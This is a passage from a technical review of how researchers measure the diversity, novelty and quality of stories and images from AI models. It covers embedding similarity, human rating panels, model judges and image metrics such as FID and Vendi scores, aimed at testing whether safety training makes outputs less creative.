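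A similarity score of 0.7 may mean only that two answers are about the same thing. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real effect remains but is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its random pairs are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

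Neither paper shows how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so human writers might make it nearly as often. The researchers tried to find out by paying people online to answer three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

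Their experiments with rewording show a second problem with embedding scores, which can rise sharply without a clear increase in the number of ideas. Telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery raised effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, from 44 to 120 across all models' answers. The effective number of ideas, counted from the labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling was less reliable for the reworded prompts because it left around 40% of the answers unclassified.

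*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) does include a human baseline. The study uses 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two human stories and two stories from each of ten models. The human stories are all 200 to 300 words long. To limit copying, the study includes only pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. A judge then chose which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story.

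In the main analysis, GPT-5 broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and the researchers compared embeddings of those parts. On 100 test cases, this method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the judge chose that candidate 80–90% of the time for most models, but it chose the human candidate only 31% of the time when the reference was also human.

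That 31% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that models converge on an average narrative. For example, if human stories were random points on the edge of a circle and the model's story were at the centre, a human story would be closer to the model's story than to another human story two-thirds of the time.

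The human figure depends on which models are in the comparison. With a different judge, it was 7% against four leading models and 50% against three small OLMo models, whose stories were unlike the human ones. The comparison is also slightly biased against the models, because "human" covers many authors while each model counts as one. But the gap remains when the judge compares different models. When the reference came from one model, annotators preferred another model's story to a human story 91% of the time.

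Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, uses a different baseline, stories written for similar prompts. The study covers 51,240 stories by five models and compares them on 213 features, such as who narrates and how the conflict ends. It measures

(D_similar − D_same) / D_similar,

where D_same is the distance between two models' stories for the same prompt and D_similar is the distance when the second model's story answers one of the three most similar other prompts. The result was 0.41, so a shared prompt made stories 41% less distant than a similar prompt did. Payam then excluded the features most closely related to each prompt, and the figure hardly changed. This check was weak, since it removed only about two features out of 213. There is no human comparison, so two people might converge just as much when given the same detailed prompt.

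Comparing one model with and without a safety measure avoids part of this problem. Both versions answer the same prompts, so similarity caused by the prompts affects both scores. A human baseline is still useful for judging how large a change is. Suppose safety training raises average similarity from 0.78 to 0.80. The gap between the model and people has doubled if people's stories for the same prompts average 0.76, but it has grown by only 7% if they average 0.50.

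### Shared meaning in different forms

The studies so far mostly reduce similarity to one number. Qiu and colleagues instead used 25 separate metrics, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They collected at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. For each metric, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where the three distances are for random pairs of answers, for different models answering the same prompt, and for one model answering the same prompt twice. If N is 1, different models are as close to each other as each is to itself. If N is 0, they are no closer than random pairs.

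For embedding similarity, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives an N of 0.91. For BLEU, which counts shared phrases, N was only 0.34. The models also differed in their use of headers (0.24) and in their stock openings (0.12) and closings (0.10). Qiu and colleagues summarise this as models saying similar things in different words. That variation in wording would reassure someone worried about every author sounding the same, but it does little to address a concern about repeated plots.

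The trend over time also depends on the metric. Across models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, embedding distance between families fell by 10%, which looks like convergence. But the sentence-by-sentence measure of meaning rose by 10% over the same period, and differences in formulaic closings more than doubled. The trend was clearer within single models, where 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly showed a model's answers to the same prompt becoming more alike.

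The study includes no human-written answers and could not hold model size constant across years, but its method is still useful for testing safety measures. If safety training made every murder story end with a sentence about where to seek help, an embedding of the whole story might barely change, but a metric for stock closing sentences would readily detect the repeated sentence.

### Novelty against earlier text

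The usual automatic test for novelty is to search for a text's word sequences in a large corpus (a collection of existing texts), ideally the model's own training data:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams of the text that do not occur in the corpus) / (all n-grams of the text).

The result depends heavily on n, the number of words in each sequence. Almost every two-word sequence in a story already exists somewhere, but a twelve-word sequence almost never does unless the model has copied it.

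The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced, combines scores over a range of sequence lengths. The score for a length L, called L-uniqueness, is the share of words in the text that do not belong to any sequence of L or more words found in the corpus. If 60 words of a 300-word story belong to sequences of at least five words found in the corpus, the story's L-uniqueness at L = 5 is 0.8.

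According to D K and Hatzel, Lu and colleagues found that professional authors scored 66% higher than language models and that alignment lowered the models' scores considerably. This is one of the more direct findings that tuning makes text less novel, although it does not isolate the effect of safety training. D K and Hatzel also cite an opposite result from Padmakumar and colleagues, who looked for output that is both original and good and found that post-training raised novelty above the average human level.

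One reason for the conflict may be that unseen word sequences can be nonsense. "The lamp ate his Tuesday quietly" probably appears in no corpus, and a model that often writes such sentences will get a high n-gram novelty score. If post-training removes them, the score falls even though the stories improve. The professional writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study found few of the rarest expressions creative, which is good evidence for this objection to n-gram novelty scores. A score that also requires quality would not reward the nonsense.

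N-gram novelty can also miss copying because it only detects exact sequences, so a model that retells *Macbeth* in new words gets a high score. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they compare outputs with whatever text is available. Hou and colleagues warn that newer models may have an advantage on such metrics because they have learned from later text. A before-and-after test of a single model avoids this problem, provided that both versions saw the same data.

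### Tests borrowed from psychology

Researchers now give language models short tests of creative thinking from psychology. In the Divergent Association Task, the model lists ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between the words, so "volcano, violin, democracy" scores higher than "cat, dog, hamster". In the Alternative Uses Test, the model lists creative uses for an ordinary object such as a bottle, and a human or model judge rates how unusual they are.

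D K and Hatzel note that some studies find models beat the average person on such tests, while others find them far behind expert writers. They add that researchers still dispute whether tests that are reliable for people work for models. Psychologists use the noun task because it may indicate how a person thinks in general, but a model may have read about the test, including examples of good answers.

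Another weakness of the noun task is that it scores variety only within a single answer, so a model that gave the same ten nouns every time could get an excellent score. To measure diversity across answers, a tester would have to run the task many times and compare the lists.

These tests also contain very little of the material that safety measures target. A model asked to list unrelated nouns has almost nothing to refuse, so an unchanged score would not show whether safety measures had affected its crime fiction. The Alternative Uses Test contains slightly more of this material, since some of the more inventive uses for a bottle are violent. If safety training removed those uses, the originality score could fall, and the tester would need to read the answers to see why.

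### How CreativityPrism combines quality, novelty and diversity

Hou and colleagues included both psychological tests above in CreativityPrism, along with the Creativity Index, short stories, programming and mathematics. Each of its 17 metrics counts towards quality, novelty or diversity. They rescale every metric to a range of 0 to 1. For each dimension, they average the metrics within each task and then average across tasks. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three dimension scores.

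A plain average allows a model to make up for poor quality with high diversity. Mistral-7B scored 0.268 for quality, 0.393 for novelty and 0.607 for diversity, giving 0.423 overall. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.374, 0.398 and 0.445, giving 0.406. Mistral-7B ranks higher, although its quality is much lower. Kim and Runco's argument for multiplying scores applies here. The cube root of the product of the three scores is 0.400 for Mistral-7B and 0.405 for Qwen2.5-7B, which reverses the order. Hou and colleagues say that the overall score is only for convenience and recommend choosing the dimension that suits the purpose.

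Models that did well on one quality metric tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of diversity metrics. Scores on different novelty metrics were often inconsistent. For example, one metric gives higher scores to stories with surprising shifts in meaning between neighbouring sentences, another gives higher scores to programs that differ from known solutions, and the correlation between them was −0.25.

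Hou and colleagues explain this by looking at what each text's novelty is measured against. The Creativity Index compares a story with existing text, the programming task compares a program with human solutions, and the Alternative Uses Test compares an idea with common associations. A model's output can be far from one of these and close to another, so an average of the scores is hard to interpret. A tester who reports that a safety measure lowered "novelty" should say which comparison was used.

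The agreement among diversity metrics also needs careful interpretation. CreativityPrism counts the noun task and the flexibility score from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, another psychological test, as measures of diversity. Both measure variety within a single answer, so neither would show that safety training had made a model give everyone the same answer.

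## Rating creative quality with people and with model judges

Word counts and embeddings can show that a model's stories have become more alike, but not whether they are good. To judge quality, researchers use human raters, a model judge or both. Suppose a tester has trained one model with safety examples and one without, has a story from each for 100 prompts, and wants to know which model writes better fiction.

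### Choosing the raters

Psychologists often rate creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It defines a work as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that this removes the need for explicit criteria, because the judges don't have to know why a story is creative as long as they agree. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* (2026) still calls the technique a "gold standard", but describes scoring creativity as notoriously cumbersome.

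*A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists Amabile's rules. The task should be open-ended and produce something judges can assess. The judges should have experience in the field, work independently, see the works in random order, and rate them against one another rather than against an outside standard. They should also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal.

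When raters score stories relative to one another, the tester has to mix both models' stories in a single set. If a separate panel rated each model's stories, both panels might spread their scores around the middle of the scale, and the averages could match even if one model wrote far better.

Expertise is also narrow. Kaufman and Baer (2012) note in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that an expert in haiku may not be the best judge of sonnets. By the same reasoning, an editor of crime fiction is probably a better judge of a poisoner's monologue than an editor of children's books.

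Experts are scarce and expensive, so many researchers use students or online workers instead. Kaufman and Baer tested this substitution with poems and stories by more than 200 college students. Experts and 106 other students (the novices) rated the works for creativity. The table gives each panel's coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently its members order the works, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

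| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Alpha for ten novices | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Alpha for all 106 novices | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between experts' and novices' ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Alpha rises with the size of the panel. If r is the average correlation between two raters and k is the number of raters, then

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

An alpha of 0.58 for ten novice raters implies an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of raters, so it would take about 29 novices to reach an alpha of 0.80 on the poems.

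But the full panel of novices rated the poems very consistently, and their ratings still had little in common with the experts'. A high alpha only shows that the raters share a standard, which may not be the one the tester intended. Kaufman and Baer give the hypothetical example of non-experts agreeing that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. They conclude that more than 100 novices might be enough for comparing groups of stories, but not for high-stakes judgements of individuals. They find the evidence more encouraging for "quasi-experts", such as graduate students in the field.

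Experts don't always agree either. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated haiku by undergraduates and agreed so little that the researchers dropped the ratings. A tester should therefore check agreement in a small pilot before paying for the full study.

### What the raters see and answer

In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* (2026), a study of art and design students, three experts first practised on examples from outside the study, using a written rubric with sample works. They then scored anonymous works in random order on seven-point scales, without discussing them, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Practice and rubrics probably raise agreement, but partly by teaching the raters a standard, which Amabile's technique deliberately avoids.

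Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote each story. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), people are systematically biased against AI creativity. That bias matters less when both stories come from models, but a rater who knows which model had safety training may expect duller stories from it. The text can also reveal which model wrote it, for instance if one model's stories end with a warning. The tester can ask raters to guess the source after they finish scoring, then check whether the scores vary with the guess.

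Raters need to see the prompt. If a user asks for a murder story and the model writes a touching story about retirement, a rater who sees only the story may give it full marks. It helps to ask raters separately how good the story is and how well it follows the prompt.

The tester must also choose between rating scales and paired choices. On a scale, each rater gives every story a number, so the tester learns how large a difference is and whether both models are bad. But some raters rarely go above 6 and others rarely go below it. In a paired choice, the rater reads two stories for the same prompt and picks the better one, so these differences in how raters use the scale don't matter. But if one model wins 60% of the choices, the tester can't tell whether the winning stories were slightly better or much better. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 stories.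 To compare two models on 100 prompts, though, the tester needs only the 100 pairs that share a prompt, each shown in random left-right order.

Some "human" ratings collected online may come from a model. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models to complete their tasks.

### A worked agreement calculation

Suppose three raters each answer yes or no to "Does the ending feel earned?" for ten stories. All three say yes to three stories and no to another three. Two get two yeses and one no, and the last two get one yes and two noes.

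Three raters make three pairs. On a unanimous story all three pairs agree, and on a split story only one does. The average agreement is therefore (6 × 1 + 4 × ⅓) / 10, or 0.73. Some of this would happen by chance. Half of all the answers are yes, so two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

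κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.47.

Now suppose all the stories are fairly good. The raters all say yes to six stories and split two to one in favour of the other four. They still agree 73% of the time, but 26 of the 30 answers are yes, so chance agreement is 0.77 and kappa falls to −0.15. The raters disagree no more often than before, but the stories now differ very little in quality. Two versions of one model may well produce such a set, so a low kappa doesn't always mean that the raters were careless.

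Kappa suits yes/no answers. For numerical scales, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the works rather than from the raters or noise. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the panel's average, and is higher for the average, so researchers should state which one they report.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

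Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted a more explicit method than Amabile's technique. They took four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) and asked eight creative-writing experts to suggest measures under each. The resulting Torrance Test of Creative Writing has 14 yes/no questions about matters such as pacing, character development and originality of theme. One question is whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. A story's score is the number of questions it passes.

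To try out the test, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and reduced each plot to one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The models' first attempts were often 20–50% too short, so the researchers had them expand each story until it was within 200 words of the original. Including the originals, this made 48 stories, averaging about 1,400 words.

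Ten new experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees, read the stories in groups of four that shared a plot. The stories were anonymous and shuffled. Three experts assessed each group, answering all 14 questions for each story and giving a reason for every answer. They then ranked the four stories and guessed who or what had written each one. Assessing a group took two hours or more.

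The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the questions on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. On originality of form, the magazine's stories passed 63.9% of the time and no model exceeded 8.3%. These models are old, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still useful.

The experts' agreement on individual questions averaged a kappa of 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. They agreed more on how many questions a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on which ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend having one expert answer all the questions for a story. However, part of that correlation must come from the large gap between the magazine's stories and the models'. Stories from two versions of one model would differ far less, so the correlation would probably be lower.

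The stories had no names on them, but the experts still attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI, so prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores. The repeated expansion may also have made the models' stories worse.

The experts' written reasons may be the most useful part for safety research. When experts failed a story's ending, their complaints included overly moralistic conclusions and unrealistic happy endings. A story in which a poisoner suddenly repents would draw the same complaint. A tester who suspects that safety training produces such endings can compare pass rates on the ending question alone.

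### Measuring single stories and the whole set together

These ratings of single stories cannot detect a loss of diversity across stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured both ratings and diversity in one experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for readers aged about 15 to 24. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five.

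A separate group of 600 ordinary readers then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had help from AI. Each story received between 9 and 14 ratings. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare the story was. The usefulness score averaged ratings of how appropriate it was for the audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. The readers gave these scores before they guessed whether AI was involved and were told the answer.

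| Compared with writers working alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The similarity score compares a story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The increases are small in absolute terms, but they amount to 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. As with Dong and Yakura's metaphors, the average rating rose while the stories became more alike.

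A tester could use the same design to test safety training by replacing the groups of writers with models trained with and without it. The statistical analysis should account for how each reader's habits affect all six of their ratings, as Doshi and Hauser's does. The usefulness score would need to change, because a good horror story could lose points for being inappropriate for teenagers, and a safety measure that made the story milder would then appear to improve it.

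### Popular taste

Lay ratings can favor stories that should score low on originality. Suppose ten readers rate two stories out of 10. All ten give the conventional story a 6. Four love the strange story and give it a 9, while the other six give it a 3. The conventional story has the higher average, 6.0 to 5.4, and six of the ten readers would choose it over the strange one. A model trained on such choices would learn to write conventional stories, even though none of the readers loved the conventional one.

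Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers prefer more predictable writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 200 short stories from 115 people, mostly not experts. Stories that a language model found harder to predict got slightly lower ratings, most clearly for effectiveness, where the correlation was −0.23. Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings but tended to agree about figurative ones.

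The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* attributes much of the sameness in models' writing to this taste. It argues that developers train models for mass popularity and treat individual differences in taste as noise. It also argues that lay raters of poems prefer the tuned models' output because it is conventional. If so, a high lay rating for a preference-tuned model partly reflects its training for popularity.

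There is still a good case for counting popular taste as value. Most fiction is for ordinary readers, and if they enjoy a story, it has served its purpose. Even the essay grants that comforting, repetitive works have their place and objects only to models that can produce nothing else. Kaufman and Baer acknowledge that experts can also be slow to recognise work that breaks the rules on which their own standing rests. They suggest matching the judges to the question. In their example, the Academy Awards may be the best guide to which films will influence later ones, and the People's Choice Awards to which will make the most money.

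Safety studies can ask ordinary readers how much they enjoyed a story and experts how original it is. If safety training lowers the experts' originality scores but leaves enjoyment unchanged, it has made the model less useful to ambitious writers while making little difference to ordinary readers.

### Testing model judges against people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model as the judge. The model takes the story and a definition of the quality being rated, and outputs a score. Whether that score can replace a person's rating depends on which quality is being rated and on the texts.

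Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their 14 questions to three language models in 2023, and the models' answers barely correlated with the experts'. Tutone and colleagues later had Llama 3.3 70B judge 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with a separate request for each quality. They compared its scores with people's using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that is 1 if two raters put the stories in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

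On the human-written stories, tau-b between the judge's ratings and people's ratings was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the only quality above 0.30. Elaboration means richness of detail, which is probably easier to detect in a text than surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its own elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, whereas people's creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise.

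The judge did worse on the models' stories, giving every one 5 out of 5 for creativity. People rated the models' stories and the human writers' stories about equally creative, at 3.27 and 3.16. A judge that gives every story full marks can't detect any effect of safety training.

The human ratings partly explain the low correlations. Each story had only 2.21 ratings on average, and Tutone and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed. If they agreed only as well as Kaufman and Baer's novices did on stories, even a judge that perfectly matched the average opinion of a huge crowd would reach a tau-b of only about 0.3. The correlation for elaboration may therefore be close to the highest possible. The correlation for surprise is harder to explain this way, unless people's ratings of surprise were almost pure noise. Translation is also a complication because 91% of the raters were native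 Italian speakers, and many probably read the human-written stories in Gemini 3 Pro's Italian version.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used more human raters and more model judges. Five people and seven models rated the same 200 short Persian literary texts, half by human writers and half by GPT-3.5. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings, averaged over the seven models. Spearman's coefficient usually gives larger values than tau-b.

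| Quality | Human-written texts | Model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The right-hand column matters more for a safety study, which compares only model-written texts. In that column, the judges did poorly on overall creativity, emotion and attractiveness. Modarres and colleagues tried showing the judges scored examples, combining several judges' votes and having judges debate, but none of these consistently helped. The wording of the instructions also affected the scores.

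The judges in both studies are older than today's leading models, which may do better. Model judges also do better on narrower questions, such as D K and Hatzel's comparisons of narratives. A tester should have people rate a sample of the stories being tested and check the judge's ratings against theirs. That check should compare stories written for the same prompt, because a judge's ratings can correlate well with people's across prompts just because it recognises which prompts produce unusual stories.

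### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Some researchers check their judge against other models instead of people. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had five models score the same 950 responses to 95 open-ended prompts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which gives more weight to larger disagreements. Alpha was 0.65 for novelty, 0.59 for quality and 0.39 for the diversity of each set of ten responses. The judge they used for their main results scored diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the other four did.

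Agreement on novelty and quality is moderately good, but Chen and colleagues warn that agreement measures consistency, not correctness. If all five models gave extra points for long responses, they would agree with one another even if no reader cared about length. Kaufman and Baer's novices likewise agreed with one another about the poems but not with the experts.

Models can also share mistakes because their developers train them on overlapping text and often on similar preferences, and four of these five judges came from OpenAI. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) add that model judges can confuse quality, diversity and usefulness with one another. Averaging the ratings of more judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share.

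### Testing a judge for bias against dark writing

A shared mistake could be especially damaging in safety research, because most model judges have had safety training themselves. If that training led them to score mild, responsible answers higher, they may mark down a poisoner's monologue for being wicked. A safety-trained model that softened the monologue would then get a higher score, and the study would report that safety training had improved the writing. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* warns that model judges may reward severe distortions of a story as "morally superior", but it offers no measurements of this effect.

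A tester can check for this bias with matched texts. A human writer produces two versions of the same scene, similar in length and style. In the light version, the lighthouse keeper teaches his replacement to trim the lamp, and in the dark version, the keeper poisons the replacement. The tester then makes a damaged copy of each, for instance by replacing fresh phrases with clichés and giving away the ending early. The model judge and readers who know crime fiction each rate all four versions for quality. The scores below are invented averages over many such scenes, on a ten-point scale.

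| Version | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Light, good | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Light, damaged | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dark, good | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Dark, damaged | 5.0 | 6.1 |

People rate the dark versions 0.15 points higher than the light ones on average, while the judge rates them 0.50 points lower, so its bias against dark writing is 0.65 points. The judge also distinguishes poorly between good and bad dark writing. Damaging a story lowers the judge's score by 2.1 points if the story is light but only 0.9 if it is dark, while people take off about the same amount from both. If the two models' stories were equally dark, a fixed penalty for darkness would cancel out, but the judge's scores would still leave out much of any real loss of quality in dark stories.

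The tester can add a softened version of each dark scene, in which the murder happens offstage and the keeper confesses. People and the judge then choose between the dark and softened versions. The tester shows the judge each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever version comes first. If people choose the softened version 45% of the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time, the judge's verdicts on softened stories are unreliable. The tester should also record any refusals to rate a text. A similar check can be run on reward models that score images.

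Published stories have established reputations, but a judge may recognise them, so new stories are better for testing. A safety-trained model shouldn't write the dark versions because it may tone them down. Human raters can be squeamish too, so it helps to ask them separately how good a scene is and how disturbing they found it.

A judge's bias against dark scenes might come from a general preference for cheerful stories rather than from safety training. The tester can add a sad but harmless version, in which the replacement drowns in a storm. If the judge marks that version down just as much, the bias is against sadness rather than crime. To show that safety training causes the bias, the tester would need to compare two versions of the same judge, one trained with safety examples and one without.

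The essay also proposes a check that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of quality. The tester separates the stories' openings from their endings, shuffles them, and asks a model to match them. If safety training makes every murderer repent in the same way, the endings will fit almost any opening and the model will make more mistakes.

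## Scoring the diversity, originality and quality of images

Images have no words to count, so nearly every image score relies on embeddings from a neural network. Suppose a tester compares an image model with and without a safety measure to see whether the measure makes its pictures of lighthouse keepers more alike, less original or worse. No single score measures all three, and the most widely used one instead measures whether generated images resemble real ones.

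### Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced that score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and uses the values in one of its last layers as embeddings. For each set, the tester calculates the mean embedding and the covariance matrix, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how those directions vary together. With m and C for the generated images and mᵣ and Cᵣ for the real ones,

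FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the entries on the matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each calculation.

If each embedding were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the means are equal and the real images have a standard deviation of 1. A model whose images are too alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets an FID of 0.25, and so does a model whose images are too scattered, with a standard deviation of 1.5. As Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides*, a tester therefore can't tell from a worse FID whether a safety measure reduced variety.

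Chen also adjusted 512 images of random noise until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The noise got an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. No ordinary model would produce such images, but the result shows how much the mean and covariance leave out. A newer embedding model would not solve the problem, according to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), because the score would still compare only means and covariances. Inception is also a poor fit for some subjects. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models' pictures of faces compared with human judgement.

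A bigger problem for creative work is that FID pools the images from all prompts, so a good score can hide near-identical images within each prompt. If a model draws a good, realistic picture for each of 50,000 prompts but would draw almost the same picture if asked again, a tester who takes one picture per prompt can't detect the repetition. Taking ten pictures for each of 5,000 prompts helps less than it seems to. If the model picks one suitable picture at random for each prompt and repeats it ten times, the mean and covariance of the whole set stay about the same on average. FID rises only because 5,000 distinct pictures give noisier estimates than 50,000.

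Calculating FID separately for each subject does not reliably solve this problem. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that, for some subjects, the usual per-subject FID gave a better score to a model with near-identical images than to a more varied one. FID calculated with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, ranked the two models correctly.

### Precision and recall

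*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed replacing the single number with two, one for realism and one for coverage. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, gave a simpler way to calculate them. The tester embeds equal numbers of real and generated images and draws a sphere around each one, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Then

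precision = (generated images inside at least one real image's sphere) / (all generated images),

recall = (real images inside at least one generated image's sphere) / (all real images).

A model that always draws the same perfect lemon has high precision, because the lemon looks real, but near-zero recall, because the spheres around its images are tiny and contain almost none of the real lemons. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found something similar in BigGAN, an older model whose images of lemons and broccoli had quite good FIDs but very low recall. In another test, precision and recall distinguished two versions of a face generator that had almost equal FIDs. One version made good faces with limited variety, while nearly all of the other's faces were visibly flawed.

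Recall can also reveal repetition within a prompt if the tester generates at least four images per prompt, because near-copies then shrink one another's spheres. But recall compares the model's images with a reference set of real ones, so the result depends on that set. If the set contains nudes and a safety measure stops the model from generating them, recall may fall because the measure is working. Using a reference set without disallowed content avoids this.

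Both FID and precision reward resemblance to existing images. A picture in a style that nobody has used before would probably fall outside the spheres that precision draws around real images, and so would count as a failure. Both metrics are better suited to checking for broken images than to measuring originality.

### Variation among images from one prompt

To measure diversity directly, the tester generates several images from the same prompt and compares them with one another. One common measure is LPIPS, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced after comparing network features with people's judgements of similarity. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the steps. Both images go through a trained classifier, and the program compares the network's activations at several layers, weights the differences, averages them over the positions in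 the image and adds up the layers:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ × (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))‖².

Here fₗ is the activation at layer l and wₗ is a set of learned weights. The diversity score for the prompt is the average distance over all pairs of images. LPIPS compares images position by position, so two pictures of the same keeper can score as quite different if he stands on the left in one and on the right in the other.

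The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items, also works on images. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* to test preference tuning on FLUX, an open image model. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts, so the highest possible score was 100. The table includes a version of the tuning that also rewards variety. DINO is an embedding model trained on unlabeled images, and PickScore and ImageReward are reward models.

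| | Before tuning | After preference tuning | After tuning that rewards variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, DINO embeddings | 5.14 | 2.82 | 5.44 |
| Vendi score, CLIP embeddings | 2.61 | 1.69 | 7.33 |
| Vendi score, PickScore embeddings | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Quality according to ImageReward | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

Ordinary preference tuning nearly halved the effective number of images by the DINO measure while raising the quality score. The loss looks trivial with PickScore embeddings, so a tester using only those could have missed it. The last column suggests that the loss of variety is avoidable. The experiment shows how much post-training can affect images even without safety training.

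People also find image diversity hard to judge. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. When the researchers did not name an attribute to compare, raters gave the expected answer only 30% of the time for sets of four and 27% for sets of eight, which is about chance. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of apples, raised these figures to 83% and 53%. Asking raters to count the different colours before answering raised the figure for sets of eight to 78%.

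The Vendi score agreed with these more careful human judgements about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models differed more. A tester could therefore ask raters about particular attributes of the lighthouse keepers, such as age, clothing and mood. Safety training might narrow the range of moods without making the clothing less varied.

### Whether the image matches the prompt

CLIPScore measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so the tester can take the cosine of the angle between a picture's embedding and its prompt's. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

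CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

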